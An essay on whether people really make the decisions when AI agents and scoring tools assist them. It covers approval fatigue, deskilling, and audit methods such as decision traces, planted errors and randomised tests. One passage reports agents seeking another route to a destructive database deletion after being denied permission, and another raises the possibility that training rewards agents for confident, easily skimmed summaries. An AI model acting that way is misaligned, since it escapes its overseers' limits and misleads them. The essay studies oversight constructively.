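Suppose the foundation's board has to set the criteria for the next grant round, so it wants to know which kinds of project have done the most good for the money. The grants manager gives the question to an agent, which works through the old grant files, makes 30 choices and produces a report within an hour.

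| Kind of choice | Example | Number | Put to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and housekeeping | Which charting software to install | 12 | 2 |
| Choices with a right answer | Whether two similar names belong to the same charity | 10 | 0 |
| Judgement calls | Whether to leave out projects that never sent a final report | 8 | 1 |

The agent asks for permission to open an archive folder and install the software, and asks whether to go back five years or ten. The manager approves both requests and picks five years. She has made one of the eight judgement calls. The agent has made the other seven, including whether someone who attended two workshops counts once or twice, and whether to divide the benefits by the foundation's grant or by the project's whole cost.

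Suppose each of those seven has a 10% chance that the other option would have put a different kind of project on top. If the chances are independent, the probability that this is true of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. The board still sets the criteria, as the foundation's commitment requires, but it starts from an answer that could easily have been different.

The agent asked about the folder but not the workshops because permission requests mostly exist to prevent damage. Opening the wrong folder might expose private data, but counting attendance differently wouldn't damage anything. A person can therefore approve every risky action while making hardly any of the decisions.

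In the Anthropic trial, the researchers knew which four choices to watch, but the manager would have to find seven judgement calls among 27 choices she never saw. If it takes three minutes to trace each choice through the agent's log and code, she needs 81 minutes, which is longer than the agent spent on the whole analysis. That may still save her time if the work would have taken her two days by hand. Longer tasks are harder to check. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) notes that agents can run for days or weeks, which may be more than a scientist has time to review. Asking the agent to explain itself is not a reliable short cut, because its answers may not reflect how it reached the result.

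### Repeated approvals

The agent could ask about all 30 choices, but people who get many requests soon stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the programming agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of these requests are presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, and the company also ran an experiment.

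A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what was being evaluated. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after the tester had answered 50 or more requests.

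An automatic check stopped 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the check let through, so using both would have stopped 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The main comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% fits what people whose job is to approve things would expect. About half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without their approval.

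People seem to pay more attention to larger questions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, but users are also in a good position to judge whether a plan matches what they want. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports a related pattern from an earlier Anthropic study, in which experienced users more often let the agent run without approving each step but also interrupted it more often.

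### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", which they think is a more fundamental problem than people clicking "approve" because they are tired.

Agents are too flexible for anyone to test every sequence of actions in advance, so someone has to judge their work while it is going on. That person is usually the user, who wants the job finished. Plans, intermediate results and requests arrive faster than she can read them, and she starts to approve them out of habit. The agent also does the work that used to keep her skills fresh and her knowledge of the task up to date. When it fails, she is poorly prepared to notice or take over.

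They add that developers often train and evaluate agents on how users respond to them. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may reward agents for writing them, which would make oversight even harder.

The experiment with dangerous commands supports the claim about habit. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop only as a possibility. Their evidence for a general decline in critical thinking is mixed in quality, and includes users' own reports and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays.

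One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate at leisure, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. They agree that better logs and explanations would help, but say these can't fix a job that consists of approving things all day. They also question the expectation that better-aligned agents will need less oversight, because training on human preferences depends on the same inattentive humans. That is a fair point about the training method, but it doesn't show that agents can never become reliable enough to need little supervision on some tasks.

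Some of their remedies, such as recording a view first and training people to evaluate outputs, apply to any AI advice. Others are specific to agents. Developers can:

- specify what the agent may do without approval
- stop it before a consequential step and show alternatives, instead of one proposal to accept or reject
- group related actions, so that the user reviews a complete piece of work and not twenty fragments
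- let software check whatever needs no judgement.

Employers can enforce breaks, split the supervision of long tasks into shifts, and move people between work with AI and work without it. They can drop targets that reward volume. They can also make sure that whoever approves the work doesn't benefit from its approval. At the foundation, that would rule out the grants manager, who needs the analysis before the next board meeting. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring how reviewers behave, but admit that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use it for other purposes. They drew these measures from earlier research and have not tested them together.

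### Finishing more and understanding less

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Iqbal and colleagues asked 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company to think aloud while they worked with an AI agent. Each had 30 minutes and the same agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, an exercise the company had used to hire data scientists.

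The data did not record who had left, and participants were told this in the instructions. They had to construct a proxy for leaving and work out what conclusions the result could support. Without guidance, the agent tended to build the proxy from the same variables it then used for the prediction. For example, it might label everyone with long hours and few meetings as having left, then predict leaving from hours and meetings. The model would appear more than 90% accurate, but it would only be reproducing the rule used to create the labels.

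Of the fifteen participants who got as far as a trained model, eleven submitted one with this flaw without noticing it. Four of those eleven were among the participants with the most data-science expertise.

The researchers rated how much of the decision-making each participant had kept, on a scale from one to five. Participants who kept more of it tended to complete less of the exercise (correlation −0.59) but explain what they had made much better (+0.73). The seven who understood their work best had completed 30% of the exercise on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven whom the researchers could score. One designer sent the agent two prompts, finished the whole exercise and showed no understanding of the model. A data scientist who correctly answered every question about their own model had finished an eighth of the exercise.

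Experts more often took the slower approach of exploring the data, breaking the problem up and questioning what the agent proposed. Only two of the eight experts ended with a complete analysis that ran, compared with six of the twelve novices. But three experts still scored zero on understanding, including one who handed the work to three sub-agents and ran out of time before reading the result.

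According to the paper's summary, people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants with high understanding scored 62% for validity and those with low understanding scored 51%, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small group. The study does show fairly clearly that people can deliver finished work they can't explain.

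Two participants had agents check the agent's work, and both submitted complete notebooks that still contained the flaw. Seven of the twelve novices were less involved than they had said beforehand, and none were more involved. They had been describing their usual work rather than an unfamiliar exercise, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, if an organisation relies on staff to report how much they decide, those least able to check an agent's work may overstate their role the most.

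All 20 people worked for one company and chose their own way of working. Thirty minutes is very short for an exercise that applicants had several days to do. The careful participants might have finished if they'd had a full day.

### What scientists want to check and keep

Researchers have to stand behind their methods as well as their answers. In November 2026, Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* reported interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists. Ai2 is a research institute that builds AI tools for science.

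Many of the scientists were happy to hand over processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and administration. They wanted to check the results against original publications, and worried about tools that find only the studies favouring a preferred hypothesis. Ai2 concludes that checking the final answer isn't enough. Researchers may also need to know which sources the agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for, and which files it opened. Ai2 groups the requirements for trust under five headings: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

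The scientists wanted to keep their own competence, among other things. An early-career biologist deliberately limited AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach one day. Another researcher asked whether a correct result was good enough if the person who produced it had learned nothing.

Ai2 found the scientists through a network from its earlier survey work, so they may care about these questions more than most. They also described what they want, which can differ a lot from what people do with half an hour left, as the novices in the think-aloud study showed.

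### Loss of skill

The biologist's worry is an old one. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes the remaining human job harder. She was writing about operators in chemical plants and similar industries who had once controlled a process by hand and now watched a computer do it.

An operator takes over only when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. But manual skills fade without use, and knowledge becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. Both develop through practice with feedback, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run plants manually, and that the next generation would lack their skills.

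Even highly motivated people can't monitor a system for more than about half an hour when little happens. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no good basis for judging its decisions, which is why Lisanne Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" in "Ironies of Automation".

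She proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also noted that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

The best-known recent measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, after which doctors did some examinations with it and some without. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop 1.6 to 10.5 points). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

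Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, lists reasons for caution. The study was a non-randomised before-and-after comparison, and the patients in the two periods differed in sex and in the use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for some differences, but they did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

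A Norwegian trial did not find the same thing. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI system, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

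| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement with AI. Neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before. A modest decline could still have gone undetected, because some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. They had also gained well over a year of practice by then, which could have hidden a decline.

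Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations. On this reading, the doctors had got used to having help and looked less thoroughly without it, and the effect may wear off once the system is gone. That seems more plausible than doctors with an average of 28 years' experience losing their skills in three months. But it offers little reassurance to an office that uses an agent every day, since its staff would be in the Polish doctors' position whenever the agent failed.

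AI may still be worth using. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. These studies measure how well people spot something that is there. Whether people get worse at judgement calls after years of leaving them to an agent is a separate question, and much harder to measure. If the foundation's staff did one analysis in ten by hand, they would give up about a tenth of the time the agent saves, which seems reasonable to protect against a loss of judgement that may not happen.

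### Automatic rules or closer engagement

Critics of having people approve every action an AI agent takes disagree about what should replace it. Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, argued against the practice in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he compared it to a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false ones, eventually misses a real emergency. He expects people who approve agents' actions to do a good job at first, then an adequate one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one.

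Amazon relies instead on layers of automatic rules. Some actions are always forbidden, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and further limits depend on the task. The logs identify each agent separately and name the person it acted for, who is accountable for what it does. These rules can also fail. Brandwine describes agents that fix on a destructive step, such as deleting a database to upgrade it, and look for another route when they lack permission. He says that telling the agent why the step would do harm works much better.

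Amazon still uses human review. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the company added senior-engineer reviews of AI-assisted changes after a series of incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice an agent took from an outdated internal page. The two policies are compatible because reviewing a few changes a day is different from approving a command every minute. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems in use.

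The other camp wants people to be more involved in the work, with tools that make this bearable. In *From Overload to Insights* (2026), an agent showed scientists a checklist of its planned steps, which they could change before it began. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system that saves its work at checkpoints and gives scientists separate audit agents, which they used to find out how the main agent had done something and to reproduce its results. The audits were useful but incomplete. In one example, all three auditors missed that a report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose and evaluate a model, which tends to make the model look better than it is.

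Closer engagement takes time, as the careful participants in the think-aloud study found, and it covers only what the plan spells out. A single checklist line such as "Clean the data" could contain ten of the 30 choices in the foundation's analysis.

Automatic rules can stop an agent from deleting the grant files, but they won't catch it deciding whether to count a workshop visitor twice, because that isn't a safety question. Brandwine's principle that a named person answers for the agent doesn't solve this, because that person can answer for a choice she never made.

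| What people do | What is left of a promise not to offload decisions |
|---|---|
| Approve every action | Very little: many approvals, few of them about judgement calls, and less attention to each |
| Set automatic rules and handle exceptions | People decide the limits and the exceptions, and the agent makes the judgement calls within them |
| Agree a plan and review at checkpoints | People make the choices that the plan spells out, if they have time to read it |
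| Review only the finished product | People decide whether to use it |

The foundation could combine the approaches. Automatic rules would deal with folders and software, so the manager would get no requests about them. Before the agent starts, she and a colleague would write down the judgement calls they can foresee and settle them. If they think of five of the eight and spend five minutes on each, that takes 25 minutes. The agent would have to stop at any other choice that might change which kind of project ranks first. If it recognised two of the remaining three, the manager would have made seven of the eight judgement calls instead of one, and answered two requests instead of three. The foundation could truthfully tell applicants that staff made the main choices behind the analysis, but not that they made all of them.

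## Checking whether the limits hold

If the foundation tells applicants that staff made the main choices, an auditor should be able to confirm it. She can find offloading by tracing individual decisions through the records. Deferring is harder to detect, because a reader who goes along with the AI signs the same form as one who agrees with it after careful thought. To tell the two apart, the auditor has to compare many decisions, and sometimes set up the comparison herself.

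### Tracing decisions backwards

The auditor starts with an outcome, such as a rejection, and works back to the application form. At each step she asks which options that step removed and whether a person had looked at the case by then. Working backwards is safer than following the written procedure, because people who write procedures tend to include only the steps they think of as decisions.

Under the foundation's original procedure, the trace for the application ranked 212th might look like this:

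| Step, from last to first | Option that disappeared | Had a person looked? |
|---|---|---|
| Software sends the letter | Correcting a mistake before the applicant hears | No |
| Software keeps only the top 40 | Funding the project | No |
| The system scores the application | Treating it as strong although it helps few people | No, but the board had approved the criterion |
| Software turns attachments into text | Using the scanned budget as evidence | No |

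The auditor lists every removal before judging which ones break the promise. Losing the budget would have done little harm if someone had later read the original file, but nobody did.

She should draw her sample from the earliest available record, such as the web server's log of submitted forms. If she samples from the list of 400 applications, she will miss the charity whose form the software rejected because its registration number contained a space.

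*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, gives a rule of thumb for sample sizes. Anyone who claims that a kind of work needs no review should have roughly 3/q clean audits, where q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. By the same rule, an auditor needs about 3/0.05 = 60 clean traces, chosen at random, to show that fewer than 5% of rejections went unread. If 5% had gone unread, all 60 would be clean less than 5% of the time. A single bad trace is enough to show that someone broke the promise.

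*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a record that would make such traces easier. For AI-generated work in their own research, AI companies would note whether a person reviewed each output, what kind of review it was, how much AI helped with the review, and how long any defect took to find. The note about AI help is easy to forget, but without it, the record would show that a person reviewed an AI system's notes even if that person had asked a second AI system to check them.

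Outsiders seldom see such records, but they can often compare the time a procedure requires with the staff time available. The foundation's new procedure takes about 75 hours of reading. If its annual report lists one part-time grants officer and a decision date a week after the deadline, outsiders can tell that something is wrong.

### What staff can and can't report

The easiest test for deferring is to ask people how much they relied on the AI, but Turner concludes from the Anthropic trial that their answers give an incomplete picture. Reasons written afterwards have the same weakness, because someone who was persuaded by the AI, someone who deferred to it and someone who agreed with it all along can write the same paragraph.

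Interviews are still useful for finding out why reviewers defer. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for organisations, recommends asking reviewers whether they feel equipped to overrule the system, while warning that they may not notice their own bias. Reviewers can't reliably report how often they deferred, but they can describe pressure to defer, such as a manager's annoyance whenever they disagree with the ranking.

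### Acceptances, catches and wrongful overrides

Many organisations can already work out their acceptance rate from the software they use. It is a weak measure by itself, and two others are needed to interpret it:

acceptance rate = outputs accepted ÷ all outputs

catch rate = wrong outputs corrected ÷ all wrong outputs

wrongful override rate = correct outputs overturned ÷ all correct outputs

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 findings, of which 80 are wrong.

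| Reviewer | Accepts | Errors left | Correct findings overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 920 | 0 | 0 |
| Catches 40% of errors, overturns nothing correct | 968 | 48 | 0 |
| Overrides 8% at random | 920 | about 74 | about 74 |
| Accepts everything | 1,000 | 80 | 0 |

The perfect reviewer and the random one have the same acceptance rate. If each finding is a yes or a no, the random reviewer ends up with about 147 wrong results, compared with 80 if nobody had reviewed anything. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" for the most demanding form of effective oversight, in which people and AI together do better than either alone. Random overriding produces more errors than the AI alone, but its acceptance rate on a dashboard looks like healthy scepticism.

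With e for the share of outputs that are wrong, c for the catch rate and w for the wrongful override rate, the relation is

acceptance rate = 1 − e × c − (1 − e) × w.

Even an organisation that knows the AI's error rate, e, can't tell from the acceptance rate alone what share of errors a reviewer catches and what share of correct findings the reviewer wrongly overturns. If e is 8%, a reviewer who catches every error and overturns no correct findings will accept 92% of findings. So will one who catches half the errors and wrongly overturns 4.3% of the correct findings.

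ThinkTech suggests that, where some disagreement is expected, an override rate consistently below 5% may be a sign of rubber-stamping. In the example, this threshold would flag the reviewer who catches 40% of errors, because she overrides only 3.2% of findings, but not the reviewer who overrides at random. ThinkTech acknowledges that a low rate could instead mean that the AI is accurate, and advises comparing it with a baseline from the system's first weeks, when reviewers were more alert. A sudden fall from that baseline is worth investigating. Setting a target for overrides would be a mistake, because the easiest way to meet it is to override at random.

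To find the catch rate, the auditor needs to know which outputs were wrong. One way is to have an expert recheck some of the outputs the reviewer accepted. Say the reviewer correctly overrode 32 findings and accepted 968. If the expert rechecks 100 of the accepted findings and finds five errors, that implies about 48 errors among all 968, and a catch rate of 32/(32 + 48) = 40%. Because this estimate is based on only five errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate is wide, from about 23% to 60%.

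A catch rate of 40% may also have little to do with the AI, since people working alone might have missed the same errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied how people check requests for a court to rule against someone who has not responded to a claim. To account for this problem, it included reviewers who had no AI. It counted over-reliance only where people with the AI followed a wrong recommendation on a point that people without it got right. By that measure, over-reliance appeared across the legal requirements but affected few cases on each. Users caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more accuracy by following its correct advice than they lost by following the mistakes they missed.

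Results can be much less reassuring on hard questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. When participants saw the model's two leading answers, their accuracy rose well above the unaided level on the 46 questions the model got right but did not improve meaningfully on the 76 it got wrong. A single average would have hidden this difference, so auditors should report results separately for correct and incorrect outputs.

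### Comparing answers before and after the advice

The foundation's readers lock in a decision before they see the AI's notes, which allows a more exact test for deferring. The reviewer who catches 32 of 80 errors may have been right about 50 of them at first and then abandoned the right answer on 18. She would have missed the other 30 anyway. Only the 18 could be cases of deferring to the AI, though more time or training might help with the 30.

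Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) review two measures of this in *Under what influence*. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who was right at first keeps that answer after receiving wrong advice. Here it is 32/50, or 64%. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who was wrong at first switches to the right answer after receiving correct advice. Someone who always switches scores 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second, and someone who never switches scores the reverse. To score high on both, a person has to tell good advice from bad.

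For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which divides the movement towards the advice by the initial distance from it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a reader expects a project to help 200 people, the AI's note has an estimate of 500, and she settles on 440. She moved 240 of the 300 between her estimate and the AI's, so the weight she gave the advice is 240/300 = 0.8. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it fully.

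Whether 0.8 is too much depends on how accurate each of them is. If the reader's typical error is h, the AI's is a, and their errors are independent with no tendency to run high or low, the most accurate mixture gives the AI a weight of

h² ÷ (h² + a²).

If the AI's and the reader's typical errors are equal, the best weight to give the AI's estimate is 0.5. If the AI's typical error is half the reader's, the best weight is 0.8, which is the weight the reader in the example gave. So an organisation can't pick a maximum weight without knowing how accurate its system has been. The measure is also unreliable when the two estimates start close together. A reader who starts at 490, sees the AI's estimate of 500 and ends at 520 gets a meaningless weight of 3.

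### What 330 clinicians did

Campagner and colleagues applied measures of this kind to four experiments in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis. They report 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the four groups they describe add up to 314 people. The AI systems were right in 70% to 80% of cases.

| Task | Clinicians | Final answers that matched the AI's | Advice that moved a decision to the AI's answer |
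|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 7% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 79% | 10% |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 72% | 19% |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 3% |
| All | 330 | 79% | 7% |

The AI changed the X-ray readers' answers about six times as often as the MRI readers', but an auditor who saw only the final answers would think it had the same effect on both groups. In every group, most of the agreement with the AI came from clinicians who had reached its answer before seeing it.

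The 7% counts all advice, including the large majority of cases in which clinician and AI agreed from the start. The rounded figures imply that clinicians first disagreed with the AI in about 27% of cases and gave way in roughly a quarter of those, which is the more relevant number for someone worried about deferring. Around three in four of the moves towards the AI's answer were to a correct diagnosis, so giving way helped on balance.

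The MRI readers, by contrast, deferred too little. When correct advice contradicted their wrong diagnosis, their odds of keeping the diagnosis were about seven times their odds of accepting the correction. An organisation that tested only for deferring too much would have rated them highly.

Three of the four experiments also recorded the doctors' confidence before and after the advice. When doctor and AI agree from the beginning, only the doctor's confidence can change. Campagner and colleagues count a drop in confidence as good reliance when both are wrong. A reader at the foundation could add a confidence rating from 1 to 6 to each locked entry in a few seconds.

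About 12,000 of the decisions came from the endoscopy study, so the pooled figures mostly describe endoscopy. Only seven orthopaedists took part, looking at 12 X-rays each, which is too few to show much about orthopaedists in general. The clinicians answered online questionnaires rather than treating patients. They also always made their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, which could have made them less inclined to follow it than clinicians who see it straight away.

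### Testing judgement calls

Catch rates and relative self-reliance need a right answer, and the choice between the hospice and the youth orchestra has none. Herdagdelen and colleagues avoided the problem by randomising the AI's preference, and an organisation can copy them. The measure is

gap = share choosing A when the AI favours A − share choosing A when the AI favours B.

In that trial, an option won about 43 times in 50 when the AI favoured it and 7 times in 50 when it didn't, a gap of 72 percentage points. If the AI had no influence, the gap would be about zero.

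The randomisation is essential because staff can often agree with the AI without being influenced by it. If the foundation's staff and its AI system each independently choose health projects over arts projects 90% of the time, they will agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, even if no member of staff ever looks at the AI's notes.

The foundation could do this with pairs of old applications that earlier readers thought equally good, but not in a live round, where a coin toss might decide which charity gets the money. For each pair, a coin toss decides which application the AI's notes favour, and a reader who has not seen the pair before picks one. Every note has to be true. With 100 choices, half under each preference, chance alone will often produce a gap of up to about 20 percentage points in either direction. With 40 choices, the margin is about 31 points. A small organisation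 can therefore detect an influence as large as the one in the trial but would probably miss a modest one. Afterwards, it should tell staff which application the notes were set to favour in each pair, and how they chose.

### Planting known errors

When outputs have a right answer, planted errors can make up for the shortage of natural ones. Airport security has used this method for years. Software inserts the image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, and the screener either flags it or lets it pass. A message then explains that it was a test. Screeners know that these images will appear but not when, they get immediate feedback, and the test doesn't require bringing a real weapon near a plane.

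Planted errors should resemble the mistakes the system makes. The tester at the foundation could take them from a list of past errors, such as a budget in euros that the system read as pounds, and write them in the style of the ordinary notes. A colleague should confirm that the file contains the evidence needed to expose each error. The test also needs plenty of correct notes, to measure how often readers wrongly override them and to keep readers from rejecting everything.

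If readers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 54%. That is precise enough to judge the team, but each reader's own score is too imprecise to judge individuals. A reader who catches two of her five errors has an interval from 12% to 77%, so ranking staff by these scores would mostly reflect chance.

*Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can also make reviewers look better than they are. Planted errors may be cruder than natural ones. They also make errors more common, and people find common things more easily than rare ones. If 1% of 400 notes are wrong, readers meet four errors in a round. Adding 50 notes with planted errors raises the share of wrong notes to 12%. The paper's attempt to compare planted with natural errors failed because the model that wrote the drafts made no natural errors in 140 briefs.

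In a further experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, when the instructions gave the error rate as 3% instead of the true 30%, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookups, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When the instructions gave the true rate, every review included a lookup and no wrong figure reached the client. Across the whole experiment, the wrong figure was corrected in all 20 reviews that included looking up a line that exposed it, and all 16 errors that reached the client came from reviews without such a lookup. Office staff may react less sharply to a stated error rate, but the result is a good reason to log whether a reader opens the passage behind each note, and another reason not to quote the supplier's accuracy figure beforehand.

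Staff who know that they are being tested will probably take more care than usual. ThinkTech considers blind checks more reliable for this reason, but harder to run. Using both expected and surprise tests helps separate what staff can do from what they normally do. If they catch 80% of errors when they expect a test and 40% when they don't, they have the skill but lack the time or the motivation. If they catch 40% in both, telling them to be more vigilant won't help. An expected test is also more informative when staff fail it, since they are unlikely to do better in their normal work.

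The log of opened passages helps to estimate the catch rate in a live round from the catch rate in a test that readers expect. Suppose readers open 90% of the passages in the test and catch 60% of the errors, but open only 50% in the live round. If they catch errors only in passages they open, their catch rate in the live round is nearer 60% × 50/90, or 33%.

Secret tests raise ethical problems. If an employer plants mistakes without warning and punishes people who miss them, staff will soon start hiding things. It is fairer to tell staff that tests take place but not when, as airports do, to show them their results, and to use the scores to change the work rather than to discipline anyone. Third parties need protection too, because a false note that a charity is insolvent might leave a bad impression even after the reader learns it was a test. The foundation should therefore plant errors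 only in copies of old applications with the names changed, and accept that its readers will know they are being tested.

### Time per decision

The time reviewers spend on each decision is the easiest evidence to collect, and it was central to a well-known dispute. In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would cover the test or treatment. Former employees said doctors then signed off denials of the mismatched claims in batches, without opening the patients' files. One former doctor said signing off 50 denials took ten seconds.

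At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000.

Cigna rejects this account. In a statement that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple code-matching software that involved no artificial intelligence and was used for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said the process automatically paid the vast majority of claims and denied nobody care, because the review came after the treatment. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* also reports Cigna's statement that a physician individually reviewed every claim that did not match, with no more than 50 sent at a time. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy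 and other basic information before approving a denial.

No court has settled who is right about the seconds. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits but let part of their case continue. Courthouse News reports that he let it continue in view of Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes a timetable in which arguments over whether the case can be a class action would run as late as March 2027.

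People can defer to a list as easily as to a language model, so the defence that PxDx isn't AI is weaker than it seems. Cigna would have a better defence if the list left nothing to interpret. Software would then be applying a rule that people had made, as in the foundation's postcode check, and a second per case would be enough. But the doctor's signature would add nothing, and the company should say that its doctors wrote the list. The patient's case in ProPublica's story is evidence that the list did leave something to interpret. Cigna refused to pay for his vitamin D test, and on appeal told him that his records showed no earlier deficiency. The test had found a deficiency, and an outside reviewer later judged the test medically necessary. This is only one case, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

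A very short reading time can show that nobody could have formed a view, but a long one proves little, because a file can stay open while nobody is reading it. Averages can hide readings that were too short. For example, 20 readings of 38 minutes and 20 of two minutes average the 20 minutes the foundation allows. It is better to time someone reading as fast as she can while still taking everything in, set that time as the minimum, and count the readings that fall below it. The count should lead to smaller workloads. According to ProPublica, Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of the cases they had cleared. Such a scorecard would encourage them to go faster.

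### An audit schedule for the foundation

ThinkTech recommends checks that use known errors every month or quarter, but the foundation awards grants only once a year, so its checks should follow the grant round. Someone outside the grants team carries out the checks.

| When | Check | Result that triggers a change | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | Compare the hours available with the 75 needed | Too few hours | Invite fewer applications or postpone the decision |
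| Before letters go out | Trace 60 rejections and all 10 awards backwards | One eligible application that nobody read, unless the board had allowed it | Trace all the others, and read any that staff missed |
| Before letters go out | Check that each reader's first entry predates the notes | One that doesn't | A colleague who has not seen the notes reads the application |
| After the round | Compare first and final decisions with the hidden ranking | A net move towards the ranking in more than 8 of 80 readings | Run the coin-flip test |
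| After the round | Count full readings under the minimum time | More than 8 of 80 | Give each reader fewer cases |
| Once a year | Plant 50 errors among 200 correct notes | Fewer than 30 errors caught | Work without notes in the next round |
| Once a year | Count correct notes that readers reject in the same test | More than 10 | Train readers on the system's particular weaknesses |
| New model or new task | Repeat the planted errors and run the coin-flip test | The result above, or a gap of more than 20 points | Withhold the notes until a new version passes |

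The comparison with the hidden ranking takes almost no extra work because the data already exist. A decision matches the ranking if the reader would fund an application in the system's top ten or turn down one outside it. Readers never see the ranks, so their first decisions can match only through shared judgement. If their final decisions match more often than their first, the notes are probably conveying the system's preferences. The notes may also be pointing out real flaws, so the trigger leads to another test rather than straight to a ban.

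Tracing 70 decisions at five minutes each takes about six hours, and the planted errors take 17 hours if each is in a different file and a file takes 20 minutes. With an hour or two for the logs, the audit takes about 25 hours in an ordinary year, a third of the time spent on the reading. The coin-flip test adds 20 hours if readers compare the two-page summaries, which is too much to do every year. A foundation that can't spare 25 hours should keep the traces and stop giving readers the notes, so that they can't defer to them.

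The pass mark of 30 out of 50 is a compromise. A team that really catches 40% of errors will almost never reach it, and one that catches 70% will fail only about one time in 20. But a team that catches exactly 60% will fail more than four times in ten, just by chance. This is tolerable because the penalty is only one round without the notes, which also shows how staff decide without AI.

If staff fail the planted-error test two years running, or the board allows unread rejections two years running, the exception has become normal practice. The foundation should then change its procedure, stop promising that its staff make these decisions, and tell applicants which ones the AI system makes.
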